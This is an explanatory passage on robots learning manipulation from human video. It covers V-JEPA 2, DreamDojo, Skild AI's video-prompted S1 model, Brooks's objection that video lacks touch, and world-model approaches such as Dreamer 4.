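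The encoder did learn something about what people do in kitchens. Epic-Kitchens-100, an expanded version of SWIM's dataset, has 100 hours of video from 45 kitchens. When the encoder's features were used to predict what a cook would do one second later, the top five guesses included the correct action 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system.

V-JEPA 2 also plans with the cross-entropy method, but the robot carries out only the first action before observing the scene again and replanning. In two laboratories absent from its training data, with ten trials per task in each, it picked up a cup and put it elsewhere in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained to imitate robot demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%. But V-JEPA 2 needed three goal images for these tasks, showing the grasp, the object near its destination and the final position.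 Assran and colleagues also had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked well.

The researchers built a second planner on Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. Although Cosmos had trained on more video than V-JEPA 2, its planner never completed the cup or box task. It took four minutes to choose each action, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. Because it was so slow, it evaluated only a tenth as many proposals per round, so part of its disadvantage came from the time needed to generate video.

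*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) enlarged V-JEPA 2's action predictor from 300 million to 8 billion parameters and trained it on data from 12 types of robot. Given only one goal image, of the final result, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials on a real Franka arm, lifted them in 50% and moved them to a new place in 27%. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. Prediction errors fell predictably with more computing power, but were already close to the lowest level the researchers expected from the current data and training method.

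Other researchers also used SWIM's idea of learning about actions from human video. *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025) introduced *DexWM*, a system trained on recorded hand movements and some robot data. DexWM grasped objects with a real robot hand in 83% of attempts.

*DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang et al., 2026) used about 44,000 hours of human video, roughly a thousand times as much as SWIM. It trained a network to compress the change between two frames into 32 numbers and treated those numbers as the action, instead of tracking hands. This method also captures arm and body movements and works when the hand is hidden.

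They ran the comparison missing from the SWIM paper. In a test with unfamiliar objects, they measured how closely predicted images matched real ones, with higher scores indicating a closer match. The model scored 19.95 without the human videos, 19.92 with the videos but no actions, and 20.34 with the inferred actions. With hand positions measured by a headset, it scored 20.47. In this test, the videos helped only when the model also had information about the actions, which supports SWIM's approach. But the gains are small, and more accurate image predictions don't necessarily improve a robot's performance.

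Gao and colleagues also used DreamDojo to choose among actions proposed by five versions of a fruit-packing policy. This improved the success rate by 17% over the best single version, but the test did not include a world model trained without human video. DreamDojo also often predicted higher success rates than the real robot achieved.

*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) provides more direct evidence that large amounts of human video help real robots. After training on 50,000 hours of first-person video with matching hand actions, its model succeeded more often on real robots than a version without that training. The gain was especially large when the scene's appearance changed. But the model also learned from robot demonstrations of each task, which SWIM did not need.

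## Pathak's argument for general robots and what Skild AI builds

SWIM's robots could learn a task in an afternoon, but only by practising it. Pathak now wants a single model that can control any robot and take on tasks it has never practised. In 2023 he and a Carnegie Mellon colleague, Abhinav Gupta, founded Skild AI to build it. Heath (2026), in *Building one AI brain for every robot*, reported that investors had recently valued the company at more than $14 billion.

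### The argument

Pathak starts from the claim that intelligence grows out of physical experience. In TheWrap's *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn’t LLMs*, an interview by Alex Kantrowitz from about August 2024, he argued that a language model could read every physics textbook and still not picture what happens to a dropped ball. He wants machines to first acquire "sensory motor common sense" by moving around unfamiliar places and adapting to them, and to learn language afterwards. The interview describes no test of the claim about language models, but the case for general robots doesn't depend on it, because a robot has to know how hard to pull a drawer whether or not a language model can picture a falling ball.

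The 2023 SWIM paper adds that everyday tasks share the same physics, so one model can learn from data on all of them. SWIM's comparison of joint and single-task models was too small to confirm this, but Skild AI has extended the idea to whole industries and to robots with different bodies. In the NVIDIA AI Podcast's *One Brain, Any Robot* (2026), Gupta argued that a rare problem in one industry is often routine in another. For example, a package in the robot's path might be unusual on an assembly line but common in a warehouse.

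Such a model needs a great deal of data, and no internet-scale collection of robot data exists to train it on. Many companies collect data by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through each task. In *Learning by watching human videos* (January 2026), Skild AI argued that teleoperation alone can't supply enough. It happens in real time, so even a worldwide workforce operating robots around the clock could not match the amount of text used to train a language model. It is also limited to places that already have a robot, usually laboratories. Videos of people, by contrast, are abundant and show many more places and activities.

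The argument about variety is stronger than the one about quantity. A thousand people working eight hours a day could record 100,000 hours of teleoperation, as much as Skild AI used in its largest published experiment, in under two weeks. Recording those hours in thousands of different homes and workplaces would be much harder.

By August 2026 Pathak was arguing that no single source is enough, because the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another. "There is no golden path," he told Wessling (2026) in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*. In *Introducing S1*, the launch post for its main model, Skild AI rated four sources as follows.

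| Source | Similarity to the robot | Variety | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Hand-held or worn capture devices | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| First-person human video | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

Pathak also believes that the first company to deploy robots widely will win, because those robots will produce the data that improves the next version, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they’re learning to think for themselves*. The plan starts with factories, then moves to places such as hotels and hospitals, and finally to homes. By August 2026 Skild AI had hundreds of robots running in factories, according to Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*. The company can use customers' data to improve its shared model only where contracts allow,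 according to NVIDIA, which supplies and invests in Skild AI.

### S1: a new task from one video

Skild AI introduced its S1 model in August 2026. A person records a video of a task, the video goes into the model's input, and the robot then attempts the task. This is in-context learning because the model's weights don't change. Language models went through a similar shift from early models such as BERT, which needed extra training for each new application, to GPT-3, which could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

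Skild AI trained S1 on episodes in which a video demonstration was the only description of the task. The demonstration could come from a different room, camera angle or body. If it shows a person putting a red cup on a shelf to the left, while the robot faces a blue mug and a shelf to the right, copying the path of the person's hand would fail. To predict the correct actions, the network has to infer what the person was trying to do, which objects correspond to each other and how much of the task remains. Because the training data contain many tasks, the robot's surroundings alone are often not enough to identify the right one, so the network has to use the video.

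In one test the company describes, its staff recorded a single first-person video of someone potting a plant, and S1 began the task on a robot 11 minutes after the recording started. S1 also cooked pancakes, made pour-over coffee and assembled a kit. These tasks took up to ten minutes, and none was in its training data. Pathak told Wessling that when the robot flipped a pancake, the team searched its "millions of hours of data" for any kind of flipping and found none.

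S1 can adapt what it sees in a video to the objects it has. In one test the video showed a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water and used that to water the plant. S1 still depends on the demonstration, though. Its success rate held up when Skild AI moved the objects or replaced them with similar ones, but fell significantly when a new layout forced the robot to do half of its actions with the arm opposite to the one the demonstration implied.

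### What the company's study measured

To find out how much the video helps, Skild AI trained two kinds of model on the same data with the same computing power. One received a video of the task and the other a written instruction, and their architectures differed only in how they took in the prompt. The company repeated the comparison with training sets ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 hours.

With 100,000 hours of training data, the video-prompted model succeeded at 66% of steps on tasks absent from that data, and the language-prompted model at 9%. On familiar tasks with only 1,000 hours of data, the language-prompted model did better, at 53% to 43%. Skild AI suggests that a model with little data can rely on irrelevant details of a video, which contains far more information than a sentence. With more data, the video-prompted model did better on familiar tasks too.

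The company then trained the language-prompted model further on the unfamiliar tasks. The model needed about 380 teleoperated demonstrations of a task to match the other model's performance after one video, and NVIDIA estimates that recording that many takes 50 to 100 hours. With 2,000 demonstrations, it reached 86%. One video is therefore a quick way to get a robot started, but conventional training still produces a more reliable robot when someone is willing to collect the data.

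These percentages are averages over the steps of a task. When a robot failed a step, a person fixed the problem so that the evaluators could score the next step. If a robot working alone had to complete ten steps, each with an independent 66% chance of success, and any failure ended the attempt, it would finish the task about 1.6% of the time. At 86% per step, it would finish about 22% of the time. The real figures could be higher, because S1 often notices a mistake and tries again, but Skild AI has not published success rates for whole tasks in this study.

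Both sets of test tasks were the company's own, and the launch post doesn't give the number of tasks or trials, or the wording of the written instructions. A short command such as "pot the plant" leaves out most of what a video shows, so a language-prompted model might do better with detailed directions for each step. The gap between 66% and 9% is so large that the video very probably helped, but outside researchers would need to repeat the test to establish how much.

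### What video leaves out

Skild AI acknowledges that videos don't show forces, torques or the sensations of touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, raised this as a general objection in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* in September 2025. He directed it at the humanoid robot companies Figure and Tesla and did not mention Skild AI. His own company builds wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment.

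Brooks begins with the fields where learning from huge datasets has worked. Speech recognition uses audio technology that engineers developed for telephones, image recognition uses cameras, and language models use writing. People invented all of these to carry sounds, images or words to somebody else, so the recordings contain what a person needs to understand them. Nobody has built an equivalent for touch. Videos of people lighting matches don't record how hard the fingers press or when the match begins to slip, no matter how many videos are collected.

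Touch matters a great deal for such tasks. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. She could still feel forces through her muscles and had a lifetime of experience with matches, which a robot learning from video would not have.

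Teleoperation doesn't necessarily fill the gap. Brooks endorses the roboticist Benjie Holson's criticism that operators get little or no sense of the forces on the robot's wrists and can't feel what its fingers touch. But Holson also points out that some useful jobs, such as folding towels, don't need this information. The objection therefore applies much more to jobs like fastening small parts than to opening drawers or moving boxes.

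Skild AI replies that video is only the first stage of training. Gupta told the NVIDIA AI Podcast, using an example from Pathak, that if watching were enough, everybody would play tennis like Roger Federer. The company's model learns the basic idea of a task from video, then practises it in simulation, where a computer can calculate every force. It then trains on a small amount of data from real robots to correct for differences between the simulator and the real world.

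This answers the claim that Skild AI relies on video alone, but a robot that has learned about forces in simulation must still detect them in the real world. The S1 launch post mentions no force or touch sensors. The best practical evidence comes from a factory project with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, where a two-armed robot running Skild AI's model installs a metal power connector in an NVIDIA computer system and fastens 16 screws. The job involves contact, but NVIDIA gives no success rate and doesn't say how the robot senses force.

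Pathak's university research supports part of Brooks's objection. Oh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FACTR 2*, a paper with Pathak as its last author, call force sensing "an essential capability" because robots can't reliably infer subtle contact from vision alone. Many cheap robot arms have no force sensors, so the researchers estimate the force from the motors:

torque from contact = measured motor torque − torque predicted for free movement

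Torque is turning force. If a motor applies 5 newton-metres and the same movement through empty air would take 3, the other 2 must come from contact. A neural network learns to predict the torque needed for movement through empty air from ten minutes of the arm moving without touching anything. When checked against the built-in sensors on a Franka arm, the estimates were off by 0.55 newton-metres on average, compared with 1.47 for the better of two earlier methods.

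Oh and colleagues used these estimates to find the moments in human demonstrations when the robot touched something. They then trained the robot more often on those moments and on the second before each contact. Across five tasks, including assembling Lego and screwing on caps, this improved progress by more than 17% over earlier methods that used force. The second before contact was especially valuable, probably because the gripper has to line up with the object then. The method requires readings from a robot's motors, so it can't recover the missing forces from a video of a person.

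In *Skild AI Provides First Look at Its General-Purpose Robotic Brain*, a July 2025 press release published by RoboticsTomorrow, Skild AI describes its model as safe around people because it is trained to apply low forces. Gupta told the NVIDIA AI Podcast that the company adds separate safeguards before deployment, so that a robot whose camera fails will stop or at least stay within set boundaries. He also named the risk of a robot falling near a child as a reason robots will take longer to reach homes. These are the company's own descriptions, without published test results.

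### Who builds the simulator

Skild AI does not describe a world model in its S1 launch post, and it left the details of training to later posts. *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026) discusses what comes after S1. In it, Skild AI argues that models that learn from human data are "capped at human capability", and it wants robots to go further by practising against themselves in simulation.

Its first example was soccer. A simulated humanoid played against recent versions of itself for the equivalent of 140 years, with a reward for scoring. It learned to dribble, tackle and shield the ball, and the company then transferred the policy to a real robot. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) notes that drills based on human movement came before the self-play, so people supplied more than the scoring rule.

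The soccer robot practised in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which, unlike a world model, calculates motion from physical laws that programmers have written down. Danijar Hafner, who developed the Dreamer agents, prefers world models for general robots. He argued on the podcast TalkRL that hand-written physics works well for walking, but that kitchens contain drawers, keyboards and many other objects with moving parts, which are slow to build in a simulator. He expects models that learn from video to provide a varied enough simulator sooner.

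Hafner's main evidence is Dreamer 4, which he and his colleagues trained on 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings. When they supplied the actions for only 100 of those hours, they got 85% of the improvement in image accuracy that they got with actions for all of them. When they supplied actions only from the game's ordinary landscape, the model still predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two very different landscapes it had seen only on video. If the same holds outside games, a robot could learn most of its physics from videos of people and would need only a little data of its own.

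Practice inside the model also improved the agent. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of games, compared with 11% for a large vision-language model that Hafner and colleagues trained to imitate the same recordings. But it found a diamond in only 0.7% of games, and its world model's memory covers less than ten seconds, while S1's longest tasks last ten minutes. The researchers also trained the world model on robot videos. People could then steer an imagined robot to pick up objects or flip a bowl, but the researchers did not use the model to control a real robot.

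Two companies, the startup Embo and the humanoid maker 1X with its World Model Lab, have also bet directly on world models.

Skild AI does use learned models of this kind to produce training data. Its founders told the NVIDIA AI Podcast that they use NVIDIA's Cosmos, a family of video-generating models, to turn each recording into many variations. NVIDIA calls these "world foundation models", but varying old recordings is different from predicting the results of a robot's next action. Pathak did not argue for or against using world models to control robots in his interviews with Kantrowitz, NVIDIA and The Robot Report, so those interviews don't show whether he still favours the approach he took with LEXA and SWIM.
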